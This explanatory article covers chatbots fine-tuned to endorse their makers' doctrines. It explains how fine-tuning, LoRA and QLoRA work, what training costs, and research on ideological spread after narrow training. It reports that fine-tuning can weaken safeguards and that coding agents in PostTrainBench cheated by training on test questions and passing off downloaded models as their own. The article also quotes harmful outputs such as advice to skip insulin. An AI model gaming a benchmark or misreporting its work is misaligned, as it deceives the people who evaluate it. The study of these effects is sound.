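# Custom AI models fine-tuned to endorse their makers' beliefs

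## What custom models are and how they can agree with their makers

A custom AI model is an existing language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that someone has adapted for a particular purpose. Most are built for routine tasks, such as answering customers' questions about a product, but some people and groups want a chatbot that affirms what they believe. Mike Adams, founder of the alternative-health website Natural News, spent more than a year building one called Enoch. He told the Man in America podcast in early 2025 that its training material included every interview he had done with the host. That November, Natural News' *Brighteon AI outperforms Google and X in exposing COVID vaccine risks* (2025) presented Enoch's answers as the truth about vaccines that Google's and X's chatbots leave out.

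Adams chose the model's training data, and the model then agreed with Adams. How strongly that agreement supports Adams's beliefs depends partly on how Adams chose the data.

### How a chat model is made

A language model is a set of numbers and a fixed procedure for using them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes layers of simple, connected processing units, loosely inspired by the neurons in a brain. The numbers, called weights, are the strengths of the connections between these units. A capable model has billions of weights, and usually no single one represents a fact or an opinion.

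To produce an answer, the program turns the text so far into numbers, passes them through the layers and calculates a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. When people say that a model "believes" something, they mean that its weights make some continuations more likely than others.

Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, the model goes through an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and predicts each next piece. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability the model gives to the pieces that actually came next. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it makes a poor assistant. It may reply to a question with another question, since lists of questions are common on the web.

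In a further stage, developers train the model on sample conversations until it follows instructions, then collect judgements about which of two answers is better and adjust the weights to favour the better kind. They also train the model to refuse some requests, such as for help with a fraud or a weapon, by reinforcing answers that decline. The even-handed tone that many chatbots take on politics also comes largely from this stage.

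This means that a model's refusals are encoded in the same weights as the rest of its behavior. Companies that run models as a service usually add other protections. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* described developers combining safeguards in training, at deployment and in later monitoring so that one failure does less damage. Skilled attackers given ten attempts still got past the safeguards about half the time.

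The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning starts with a finished model and trains it further on a small set of chosen examples, which changes its weights slightly. *How easy is it to get AIs to talk like a partisan?* (Blumenthal, 2024) gives the harmless example of a skincare company that wants a model to answer questions about its products. The article is about a finding by Kai Chen, Kristina Lerman and colleagues at the University of Southern California that as few as 100 examples could change a model's political behaviour.

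Sherief Reda, a professor of engineering and computer science, took on a similar challenge. He explained in Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned* that his team wanted to know whether someone with a laptop and about a day could override a developer's efforts to control a model's behaviour. They did it by showing the model a question with two answers, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, and training it towards one and away from the other.

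### Three ways to customise a model

Fine-tuning is the most thorough way to customise a model, and many custom chatbots do without it. One line shows what the alternatives are:

P(answer | system prompt, retrieved passages, conversation; weights)

This is the probability of a given answer, which depends on everything after the bar. The items before the semicolon are text that anyone running the chatbot can change in seconds, while the weights change only through training.

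Suppose a society devoted to Henry George, the nineteenth-century economist who wanted a single tax on land to replace all others, wants its own assistant. A visitor asks the assistant whether a tax on land is fairer than a tax on wages. An ordinary chat model would probably argue both sides. It might say that taxing land punishes no one's work, because nobody made the land, but that a pensioner may own a valuable plot and have very little income.

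The society's quickest option is a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It might read, "You speak for the Single Tax Society and hold that land is the only just thing to tax." The chatbot then endorses that view and argues for it. But the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, and a visitor who asks for the strongest objections will often get good ones.

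With retrieval, software searches a chosen collection, here the society's pamphlets, for passages that bear on the question and gives the best few to the model as it answers. The chatbot might tell the visitor that the society's founding pamphlet calls land rent common property, and link to the page. Whether the chatbot reports this view or adopts it depends on its other instructions. Retrieval also has many uses that don't involve doctrine. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, offers a chatbot that draws only on sites the company considers reliable. The head of the fact-checking site Snopes, a partner in the project, stressed that readers need citations to verify the facts.

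To fine-tune a model, the society would write a few hundred questions about land and rent, attach the answers it wants, and continue the training on those. A visitor who then types only the question, with no instructions about which side to take, gets a yes, probably in the society's own tone. The answer will usually cite no source, because the examples remain in the model only as small changes spread across a great many weights. Adams blurred this point on Man in America when he compared Enoch with a shelf of survival manuals and promised answers drawn "authoritatively from all the material that has gone into it". That describes retrieval better than training. A model working from its weights alone cannot check its answers against the manuals, and it may produce a confident instruction that no manual contains.

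Where the training took place determines who can reverse the change. In hosted fine-tuning, a provider such as OpenAI trains the model on its own computers, can inspect the training data and keeps the weights. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, alter and run the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall such models after release, that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run them without monitoring.

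| Method | What it alters | How long it lasts | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The text ahead of the conversation | Until someone edits it | The operator, at once; a user can sometimes talk the model out of it for one conversation |
| Retrieval | The passages beside the question | While the collection stays connected | The operator, by changing or disconnecting the collection |
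| Hosted fine-tuning | Weights on the provider's computers | Until someone retrains or deletes the model | The customer, by returning to the standard model; the provider, by withdrawing the custom one |
| Fine-tuning an open-weight model | Weights on the maker's own machine | As long as any copy exists | Whoever holds a copy, for that copy only |

Fine-tuning can be very easy to undo for whoever has the model's files. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed, so the owner can restore the original model by removing the add-on. A visitor to the society's website can't do this, and may not know that there is anything to remove.

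Training also seems to push a model further than prompting does. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) compares two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One was fine-tuned on 200 economics questions with right-leaning answers in dry academic prose. The other was the unaltered model with five of the same examples in its system prompt. Both moved to the right on subjects that the examples never touched, but the prompted version moved only a fraction as far. Some of that gap may come from the difference in the number of examples. Still, outsiders have good reason to ask which method a chatbot's maker used.

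It can be hard to find out which of the three methods a bot uses, because people say "trained on" for all of them. A bot "trained on" the works of some thinker is often a commercial model with a system prompt and a folder of documents. When Adams first announced his project, the surgeon David Gorski guessed that Adams would train a model on the contents of his own websites. In *A quack is launching his own AI chatbot in 2024* (2023), on his blog Respectful Insolence, Gorski also wondered whether the "AI" might just be Adams's old search software under a new name. One reader commented that ChatGPT already had tools for "doing exactly this", where the customer supplies the documents it should "know" and writes some rules. Those tools use retrieval and a system prompt, without training a model.

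If the single-taxers have only written a prompt, they are still using the provider's model, with its refusals and its knowledge of the other side, and the provider can shut the service off. If they have changed the weights, the training may have changed more than the model's view on land, and reading the prompt will not reveal those changes. "We trained an AI on the evidence and it reached our conclusion" also sounds more like a finding than "We told a chatbot to take our side," even if the visitor sees the same answer on the screen.

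### Endorsing a doctrine and agreeing with a user

A doctrine-endorsing model affirms a fixed set of beliefs to every user, whereas a sycophantic model agrees with whatever its current user believes. For example, a model fine-tuned to endorse replacing all other taxes with a land tax would endorse that policy even to a landlord who opposes it. A sycophantic model would agree with the landlord that the tax is theft, and with a supporter that it is just.

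The person who built the model will have trouble telling whether it endorses his doctrine or is merely sycophantic. He asks his questions as a believer, so either kind of model will give answers that agree with him. To tell them apart, he would have to pose as someone who disagrees and see whether the answers change.

The distinction is harder to draw in real models, because training meant to instil a view can also change how readily the model gives way to users. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100 questions about food safety. One set of answers was accurate but written in the style of a glossy wellness magazine, with an emphasis on purity and contamination. Training on it lowered the model's score for pushing back against users with dangerous delusions from 0.74 to 0.58. Training on outright pseudoscience lowered the score to 0.10, though neither model had been trained to flatter.

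Training can also affect which users a model gives way to. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on political text from Wikipedia and another on political text from Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. It then measured how often each model ended a debate by adopting the user's position. The original model and the Wikipedia copy were more receptive to users on the left, while the Grokipedia copy was more receptive to users on the right, especially the radical right. The paper presents this reversal as a descriptive pattern, so it should not be given too much weight. But the Grokipedia copy seems to mix the two tendencies, still yielding to its users but more readily to those who share the outlook of its training text.

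### When agreement becomes validation

A self-validating model is a custom model built to affirm certain beliefs, whose makers or users count its agreement as support for those beliefs. The definition depends on how people use the model's answers, whatever the beliefs are.

A diocese might put an assistant on its website to explain what the Catholic Church teaches about baptism. The assistant will follow the catechism every time, and an atheist could use it to learn something true about Catholicism. No one is treating its answers as proof of anything except what the Church teaches. If the parish newsletter then announced that artificial intelligence had confirmed the doctrine of baptism, the assistant would become a self-validating model, even though its weights had not changed. A political party could do the same with a chatbot built on its manifesto, and so could an astronomy club with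 a model trained to affirm that the Earth goes round the Sun. The club's belief is true, but the model's agreement would still not be evidence for it.

Natural News fits the definition. In its summary, it faults Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1 because they "parrot pharmaceutical industry talking points", and credits its own chatbot with revealing toxic ingredients in COVID vaccines, including graphene oxide, which the vaccines do not contain. It judges the models against its existing position and gives its own the top mark. This need not involve bad faith. Adams told Man in America that producing the model was the most important thing he had ever done.

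Whether such models are a curiosity or a real problem depends partly on how easily someone with little money can make a model hold a doctrine reliably, and on what else the fine-tuning changes, including the model's refusals. It also depends on who is building these models and whether a model's agreement with its maker can ever count as evidence. Their effect on the people who talk to them matters too. Reda's team had not tested this when they presented their work in 2024, but named it as their next step. If some of these models do harm, someone must be able to stop them, which is easier when a model runs on a provider's servers than when it is a file on a stranger's laptop.

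## How fine-tuning became cheap

Training a model on the Single Tax Society's few hundred questions about land would be a very small job. At late-2026 prices, the computing would cost less than a postage stamp. Five years earlier, it would have been a job for a large company. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reported that ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, took 1.2 terabytes of memory on graphics cards, the chips that do the arithmetic for most AI training. That was far more than any single card held. Since then, engineers have learned to train far fewer numbers and store the rest more compactly, and coding agents have taken over much of the technical work.

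### A training run from start to finish

The society would begin by collecting its questions and answers. Most groups have plenty of text, but pamphlets, sermons and podcast transcripts are rarely written as answers to questions. Groups usually give each passage to a stronger model and ask it to write, say, ten questions that the passage answers, with answers in the author's voice. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), Thinking Machines, an AI company that focuses on customisation, also used data generated by other open models in the final phase of training its own model, Inkling.

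Someone should then read the results, because the stronger model may have put both sides of the argument back into the answers. Reading a few hundred examples is feasible, and a small set can work well if the examples are good. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) found in *QLoRA* that one set of 9,000 examples produced a better chatbot than another of 450,000.

Next, the training program measures how far the model is from giving the wanted answers. It feeds in a question and the answer so far, then looks up the probability that the model gives to the next token (a word or piece of a word) of the wanted answer. It does this for every token and adds up the results:

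loss = −Σ ln P(next token | question, answer so far)

Suppose the society's answer to the question about land and wages starts with "Yes", and the model gives that word a probability of 0.05. The word then adds about 3.0 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the word adds only about 0.1. The loss doesn't depend on whether the answer is true, so training lowers it the same way for a false answer.

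The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, as in pretraining, and moves on to the next batch of examples. The size of each adjustment depends on a setting called the learning rate. If the rate is too low, the model barely changes, and if it is too high, the model can start producing nonsense. With a small dataset, the program usually goes through all the examples several times.

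A falling loss shows only that the model is getting better at reproducing its training examples. To test whether it has learned the view behind them, the society would have to keep some questions out of the training data and ask them afterwards in different words. It should also ask about cooking and arithmetic, to check whether training has damaged the model's other abilities. If the answers are good enough, the last step is to load the model onto a server or a laptop and connect it to a chat window.

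### Training a small add-on

The weights of a language model sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in every table. LoRA leaves each original matrix W alone and learns a correction to add to it:

W' = W + BA

The customised model uses the matrix W'. B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and their product BA is the same size as W. The shared dimension of B and A is the rank, which the person running the job chooses.

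A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a common size in a model of about 8 billion weights, holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B and A each have 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, so the program trains 131,072 values, or 0.78% as many as the original matrix holds. B starts as all zeros, so BA is also zero and the model is unchanged when training begins.

Building the correction from B and A limits which matrices it can be. A rank-16 correction is a sum of 16 simple patterns, each made from one column of B and one row of A. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a finished model needs only a simple change of this sort, and their experiments supported this. On GPT-3, a rank of one or two could be enough, even though the full matrix had a rank of 12,288.

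LoRA cut the memory needed to train GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. In one set-up, it also shrank the file that stores each customised version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, about the size of a few photographs. A company could keep a hundred custom versions of GPT-3 in little more space than one. The owner can also permanently add the LoRA weights (BA) to the model's original weights (W). The model then runs at its original speed, with no separate add-on for anyone to notice.

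LoRA's main gain is in memory, and its saving in arithmetic is smaller. For a square matrix with N rows, full fine-tuning takes about 3N² multiplications per token, while LoRA at rank R takes 2N² + 6NR, or 67% as many in the example above.

Even so, the frozen weights have to fit on the card during training. Quantisation shrinks them by storing each number less precisely. QLoRA, a method from Dettmers and colleagues, stores each frozen weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which allows only 16 different values. The software divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block its own scale, so that one extreme number doesn't reduce the precision of all the others. During training it converts the weights back to 16 bits as it needs them, and it keeps the add-on in 16 bits throughout. QLoRA reduced the memory needed to fine-tune a model with 65 billion weights from more than 780 gigabytes to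 less than 48, which fits on one professional card. A model half that size fitted on a 24-gigabyte consumer card and took less than 12 hours to train. In Dettmers and colleagues' tests, the rounding did not measurably reduce performance.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which retrains the whole model, on models from the Llama and Qwen families, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA learned just as well on small and medium-sized sets of instructions, as long as all the model's layers had add-ons. Hu and colleagues had put add-ons only in the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another. This worked less well, even with the same number of trained values. LoRA also fell behind when the dataset was too large for the add-on to absorb, and in some cases when the program processed many examples at once.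 Its best learning rate was about ten times the one for full fine-tuning, which is easy for a beginner to get wrong.

The article also gives figures for roughly estimating how much training text is too much for LoRA. A network can store at most about 2 bits per trained value, and a token of ordinary text carries about 1 bit that the model could not have predicted. If the society has 200 answers of 300 tokens each, they contain about 60,000 bits. The smallest possible add-on for an 8-billion-weight Llama model, at rank 1, has 3 million values and can store about 6 million bits, a hundred times what the society needs. An archive of 100,000 articles with 1,000 tokens each holds about 100 million bits, which would take a rank of at least 17. These figures are for memorising the text word for word. Picking up its general outlook should take much less, so LoRA probably has enough capacity for nearly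 any doctrine.

### What a run costs

Thinking Machines sells fine-tuning by the token through a service called Tinker. In November 2026, the company's *Models & Pricing* listed training for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, at $0.44 per million tokens. The price had been $0.40 until July, according to Huynh's *Tinker Model Pricing* (2026), on the blog of the cloud-computing company Beam.

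The society's 200 examples of 300 tokens, with four passes through the set, come to 240,000 training tokens:

200 × 300 × 4 = 240,000 tokens; 0.24 × $0.44 = $0.11

A publisher with an archive of 100,000 articles, each 1,000 tokens long, could put all of it through the model once for the price of a restaurant meal:

100,000 × 1,000 × 1 = 100 million tokens; 100 × $0.44 = $44

Larger models usually cost more to train, but not always. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token, and Tinker prices them by how many weights they use. This is why GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, costs less to train than the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

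| Model | Total weights | Weights used per token | Price per million training tokens | 200 examples, four passes | 100,000 articles, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | $0.396 | $0.10 | $40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | $0.44 | $0.11 | $44 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | $4.103 | $0.98 | $410 |
| Inkling | 975 billion | 41 billion | $5.61 | $1.35 | $561 |
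| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | $32.00 | $7.68 | $3,200 |

These sums cover only the training, which may be the smallest expense. If the society had Kimi K3.1 Pro write its 200 answers, at Tinker's price of $25 per million output tokens, they would cost $1.50, about fourteen times as much as training Qwen3-8B on them. For the publisher, having Kimi read the whole archive and write an equal amount of new text would cost about $3,100, against $44 for the training. A cheaper model would reduce these costs a great deal. Kimi would cost more than these estimates, because it also uses tokens to reason at length before it answers.

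Failed runs also add to the cost. Hugging Face's *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (2025), a tutorial from the company that hosts most of the world's open models, lists badly formatted data as the most common cause of failure. It recommends a 50-cent trial on a few examples before a $30 run. Even a run that finishes may produce a model that repeats its training examples or hardly differs from the original, and the maker then has to change the data or the settings and pay again.

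Keeping a chatbot online can cost much more than making it. Tinker's product for serving models to the public is still in beta and covers only the Inkling family, so the society would have to host its Qwen model elsewhere. The cheapest GPU in Hugging Face's tutorial rents for about 75 cents an hour, or $540 a month if it runs continuously. Running the model on a computer the society already owns costs only electricity, but may be too slow for a busy website.

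The cost of the skill and patience is hardest to estimate. Someone has to decide what the model should say, check whether it does, and work out what went wrong when it doesn't. Adams spent more than a year on Enoch, and probably spent little of that time waiting for a graphics card.

### Renting, training at home and using an agent

With Tinker, the customer writes a short program and supplies the examples, while Thinking Machines runs the calculations on its own machines and restricts what customers may build. Tinker has become more important now that OpenAI is closing its own fine-tuning service. Unlike OpenAI's service, it offers mostly open-weight models, so a customer who loses access can usually train the same model on the same examples elsewhere. That may even be cheaper, since Huynh estimates that for small models Tinker costs two to four times as much as renting the graphics cards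 directly, although Beam has an interest in the comparison.

The software for fine-tuning at home is free. Dettmers and colleagues published their code and built it into Hugging Face's widely used tools, and researchers are still lowering the hardware requirements. *AQLoRA* (2026) presents a faster version of the method on older and smaller cards, meant for groups without modern equipment, and acknowledges that cheaper fine-tuning is "cheaper for harmful adaptation too". When people fine-tune a model at home, nobody outside the household sees the training data or the finished model.

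Until recently both routes required some programming. Hugging Face's December 2025 tutorial shows how to have a coding agent do the programming. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, are programs in which a language model writes and runs software for the user. The user types a sentence naming a model and a dataset. The agent checks the format of the data, picks a suitable graphics card, estimates the cost and waits for approval. It then starts the job, reports progress and helps diagnose errors. Afterwards it can convert the model into a format that runs on a home computer.

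The example in the tutorial took about 20 minutes and cost about 30 cents, with a tiny model of 0.6 billion weights. For models of 3 to 7 billion weights, the company suggests a budget of $15 to $40. The user still has to set up accounts and paste in a few commands. Anthropic's *Hugging Face Skills* page lists 34,575 installs of the plugin, but the plugin does many other things, so far fewer people may have trained a model with it.

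A tutorial naturally shows a run that works. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) set agents a harder test. It gave them a model that had only been pretrained, one high-end graphics card, an internet connection and ten hours to make the model score well on a given test, such as one in mathematics or programming. The agents had no starter code, no training data and nobody to ask, so they had less help than even a complete novice could offer.

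In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make a small Google model better at programming. It found a public dataset, wrote the training program and started training on more than 200,000 examples. The training timed out after nearly six hours, 38% of the way through. Claude cut the data to 20,000 examples, found a missing file that had stopped the model from loading, and used the remaining time for a slightly larger training run. The model's score went from zero to 37%. The whole task took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in fees for Claude, plus up to $30 for the graphics card.

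Models tuned by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2% across all the tests, while the versions tuned by the models' developers averaged 51.1%. But agents sometimes beat the developers when the target was narrow. One agent tuned a Google model to score 89% on a test of calling software functions correctly, where Google's own version scored 67%.

Making a model endorse a doctrine seems closer to the narrow kind of task. The maker wants one behaviour, can easily check for it, and can start from a finished chat model instead of a raw one. Rank and colleagues did not test this, however. They also caught agents cheating. Some trained on the test questions, and some downloaded a model that others had already tuned and submitted it as their own work. A programmer could spot this in the logs, but a layperson would have only the model's answers, which might look fine.

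The March 2026 scores are also out of date. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a paper from November, runs the same benchmark with newer agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and with several systems designed for this kind of training. Lack of skill may not keep many people from fine-tuning models for much longer.

### How good a model people can tune

Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples can change what a model says about land, but it won't make the model much more capable, so the quality of a custom model depends mostly on the model its maker started with. The most capable models are closed, meaning their developers keep the weights private. Open-weight models are some months behind, but anyone who wants full control has to start from one.

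In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the delay between closed and open models by finding the day when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on a capability index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, was at 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka points out that developers may have had models this good in private for longer.

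The gap varies with the skill. The research group Epoch AI used its own index to put the average at four months for January to May 2026. Its running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives six to seven months for cybersecurity in October and about seven for reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture in September. No one seems to have measured the gap in explaining and defending a position in fluent prose, which is the main task of a doctrinal chatbot. It may well be smaller, since models could do that competently long before they could find flaws in software.

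The models people can run at home are further behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag may be longer in everyday use.

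Model size is much less of a barrier for someone willing to rent computing power. Training Kimi K3.1 Pro on the society's 200 examples would cost $7.68 on Tinker and give the single-taxers a chatbot about as capable as the best one publicly available three months earlier.

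## How training data gives a model a doctrine

In early 2023, the researcher David Rozado spent less than $300 fine-tuning Davinci, an OpenAI model closely related to ChatGPT, to express conservative opinions. He had just given 15 political quizzes to ChatGPT, then a few weeks old, and 14 of them had placed it on the left. *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023) explains how he made the conservative model, which he named RightWingGPT.

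He started with 354 answers to quiz questions and a few hundred longer answers, which he selected by hand and based partly on conservative writers such as Thomas Sowell and Roger Scruton. (His report gives 224 longer answers, but his original blog post, as quoted in a forum thread called *The Crazy Years*, gives 489.) According to the post, he then used another OpenAI model to reword the examples, bringing the total to 5,282. Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* quotes him as wanting "roughly a mirror image" of ChatGPT's views. He wanted the new model's answers to favour low taxes, traditional families, a strong military and fewer civil liberties in return for protection from crime and terrorism.

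RightWingGPT gave right-leaning answers even on political quizzes that Rozado had kept out of the training data, though this test was easier than it sounds because such quizzes all ask about much the same things. Rozado meant the model as a warning, and argued that AI systems should stay neutral on questions of value, such as abortion, while stating settled facts, such as that vaccines do not cause autism.

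*The political preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) repeated the exercise a year later with GPT-3.5 and much more text. Rozado trained a new RightWingGPT on 31,848 passages, including articles from *National Review*, and a LeftWingGPT on 34,434, including articles from *The Atlantic*. He trained a third model, DepolarizingGPT, on the work of a think tank that tries to reconcile left and right. All three moved in the direction he intended. DepolarizingGPT scored near the centre, but Rozado pointed out that a model can also get a central score by giving extreme answers that cancel out.

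Rozado both trained and tested his models on politics in general. A group with a single cause would also want to know whether training a model on that cause affects its other opinions.

### Opinions on topics outside the training data

In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write roughly 6,000 questions on six political topics (crime and guns, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science), each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B, a small open-weight model, on 1,000 answers about one topic at a time, after removing any question that touched on the other five.

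GPT-4 labelled the trained models' answers as left, right or neutral, which gave each model a score on each topic:

S = share of right-leaning answers − share of left-leaning answers

Scores range from −1, for a model that always takes the left's side, to 1, for one that always takes the right's. Before training, both models leaned left on most topics. Training usually shifted them in the direction the data leaned, even on topics the data didn't cover. For example, GPT-3.5 trained on right-leaning answers about race also gave strongly right-leaning answers about science. Some shifts were close to 2, the largest possible.

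Training on as few as 100 examples about one topic could shift a model's views on another. After 100 left-leaning answers about gender, Llama-2 scored close to −1 on the economy. The effect on immigration was less predictable. The same 100 answers moved the model's immigration score from roughly neutral to about −0.7, but 100 right-leaning answers about gender hardly changed it. Chen and colleagues also mixed 1,000 answers about gender into 52,000 ordinary instructions. The model's views on other topics still shifted substantially, even though the political examples made up only about 2% of the data.

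These scores probably overstate how partisan the models would be in ordinary conversation. The paper's prompt template calls for a response that reflects "a distinct political ideology", so the models had little room to stay neutral. GPT-4 also both wrote the training answers and graded the results, so a model could have scored well by copying GPT-4's phrasing. To check this, Chen and colleagues gave the models the Political Compass test, a set of 62 statements written by people, and found shifts in the same directions.

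Also in 2024, *PoliTune*, by Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, described the project that Reda had framed as a challenge for someone with a laptop. The researchers collected right-wing posts from Truth Social and left-wing posts from Reddit. A large open-weight model removed posts with little substance and wrote an instruction for each remaining post that the post could answer. The posts had the intended slant, but their muddled arguments and uneven style could make a model trained on them unreliable, so the researchers had the large model write cleaner answers on the same subjects, and then pairs of opposing answers.

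One of the right-leaning pairs was about how to check a source's credibility. The preferred answer named the Heritage Foundation, Fox News and Breitbart, and the rejected answer named the *New York Times* and the BBC. A model that learns which sources to trust from examples like this may apply that lesson to any subject.

### What 200 economics answers change

Chen and colleagues used openly political training data. Graham and colleagues wanted to know whether a model would also pick up an outlook from material that hardly looks political. They use the term "ideological generalisation" for the spread of a stance to topics that the training data doesn't cover.

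Most of the experiments fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 questions with answers in measured prose. All the sets passed OpenAI's automatic screening of training data. For the main experiment, Claude wrote a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each of 200 economics questions, under instructions not to mention parties, politicians or culture-war topics. One question was what determines the best tax base, and each of the three answers could have come from a respectable textbook. The right-leaning answer was that taxes on capital and profits discourage investment, so taxing consumption is better. The left-leaning answer was that wealth is concentrated at the top and that the lower tax rates on capital gains should end. The balanced answer weighed efficiency against fairness.

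The researchers then asked the original and fine-tuned models about ten other subjects, such as criminal justice, education and cultural taste. GPT-4.1 rated each answer from 0 for the right to 1 for the left. The shift on question p, along a dimension k such as social values, is

Δₖ(p) = s̄ₖ(p, fine-tuned model) − s̄ₖ(p, original model)

where s̄ₖ is the average rating over several answers to the same question. If the original model averages 0.65 on a question about prison sentences and the fine-tuned one averages 0.35, the shift is −0.30, towards the right.

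Averaged over the ten subjects, the right-leaning economics data moved GPT-4.1's answers 0.186 to the right, and the left-leaning data moved them 0.168 to the left. Other averages in the paper put both shifts at about 0.20. The balanced data moved answers slightly to the right, by about 0.05. The right-leaning data shifted answers on criminal justice the most, by 0.32 to the right. Answers about shopping and daily routines shifted too, but answers about whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing hardly changed.

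One test suggests that part of the effect is closer to word association than to a political outlook. The researchers asked models which way to turn at a fork or stir a pot. Models trained on left-leaning economics chose "left" more often than the original model did, and models trained on right-leaning economics chose "clockwise" and "starboard" more often. None of them changed their choices between east and west.

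The main result holds without GPT-4.1 as the judge. Three other models rescored the answers and agreed on the direction of 97% to 99% of the clear shifts. The researchers also gave the models 159 questions with one left-leaning and one right-leaning option, which need no judge. The original model chose the left-leaning option 70% of the time, compared with 42% after right-leaning training and 86% after left-leaning training.

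A model that shifted to the right could still end up left of center. GPT-4.1 started at −8.4 on the Political Compass's economic scale, which runs from −10 (left) to 10 (right). Fine-tuning on the right-leaning economics data moved it to −4.0. On the Wahl-O-Mat, an official German quiz that matches voters with parties, the fine-tuned model still agreed most with the Greens.

A set of 100 short answers about music had a far stronger effect. The answers preferred country to hip-hop and never mentioned politics. The model trained on them scored on the right of the Political Compass and agreed 89% with the AfD, the party furthest to the right in the German parliament, compared with 24% for the original model. The answers were not purely about musical taste, though, as one recommended songs for children with "lyrics that aren't filthy".

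The researchers also trained the model on data that a business might use. Fifty workplace advice answers, which tended to trace individual complaints to systemic causes, moved the model by +0.152, about 90% as far as the left-leaning economics data did. Practical answers about pricing, forecasting and investment moved it by −0.135 or +0.131, depending on their slant. A company could train a personnel assistant on such advice without realising that the assistant's answers about policing had also changed.

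Graham and colleagues tested whether human writing has the same effect, using questions and answers from think tank websites. Text from think tanks on the right moved the model by −0.07, and text from those on the left moved it by +0.11. This test is weaker because the texts were openly political and some covered the same subjects as the test questions.

### Extreme answers and dangerous delusions

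An average can hide a few very bad answers. Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 85 prompts to draw out extreme right-wing views and 85 to draw out extreme left-wing ones, and scored the answers from 0 (no extreme content) to 1 (fully extreme). In 40 more prompts, a user describes a dangerous delusion or plan, such as skipping chemotherapy. For these, a higher score means the model pushes back more.

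| Training data | Examples | Right-wing extremity | Left-wing extremity | Pushback on delusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Balanced economics | 200 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Right-leaning business advice | 62 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Workplace advice | 50 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
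| Right-coded music taste | 100 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Left-coded music taste | 100 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Accurate food safety, wellness style | 100 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Food-safety pseudoscience | 100 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

In one of the answers behind these numbers, a version of the right-leaning economics model attributed most of the gap in average IQ between Black and White people to genes, a pseudoscientific claim that the original model had dismissed. When asked for the best case for violent revolution, the left-leaning economics model argued that redistributing power usually takes violence or a credible threat of it.

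The slant of the data can't explain all of this. Balanced economics data raised the right-wing score to 0.28, as much as right-leaning economics data did, and the right-leaning data raised the left-wing score even more. Training on 200 confident academic answers may have reduced the original model's caution. The music results are harder to explain that way, because the two datasets were similar in length and style but produced right-wing scores of 0.65 and 0.28.

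The food-safety models failed in a different way. When a user with type 1 diabetes reported skipping insulin because of blocked chakras, the one trained on pseudoscience replied that, once the energy pathways clear, "your pancreas remembers its true ancient function". Its score on school-level maths also fell from 94.6% to 78.4%, while all the other models stayed within one percentage point of the original.

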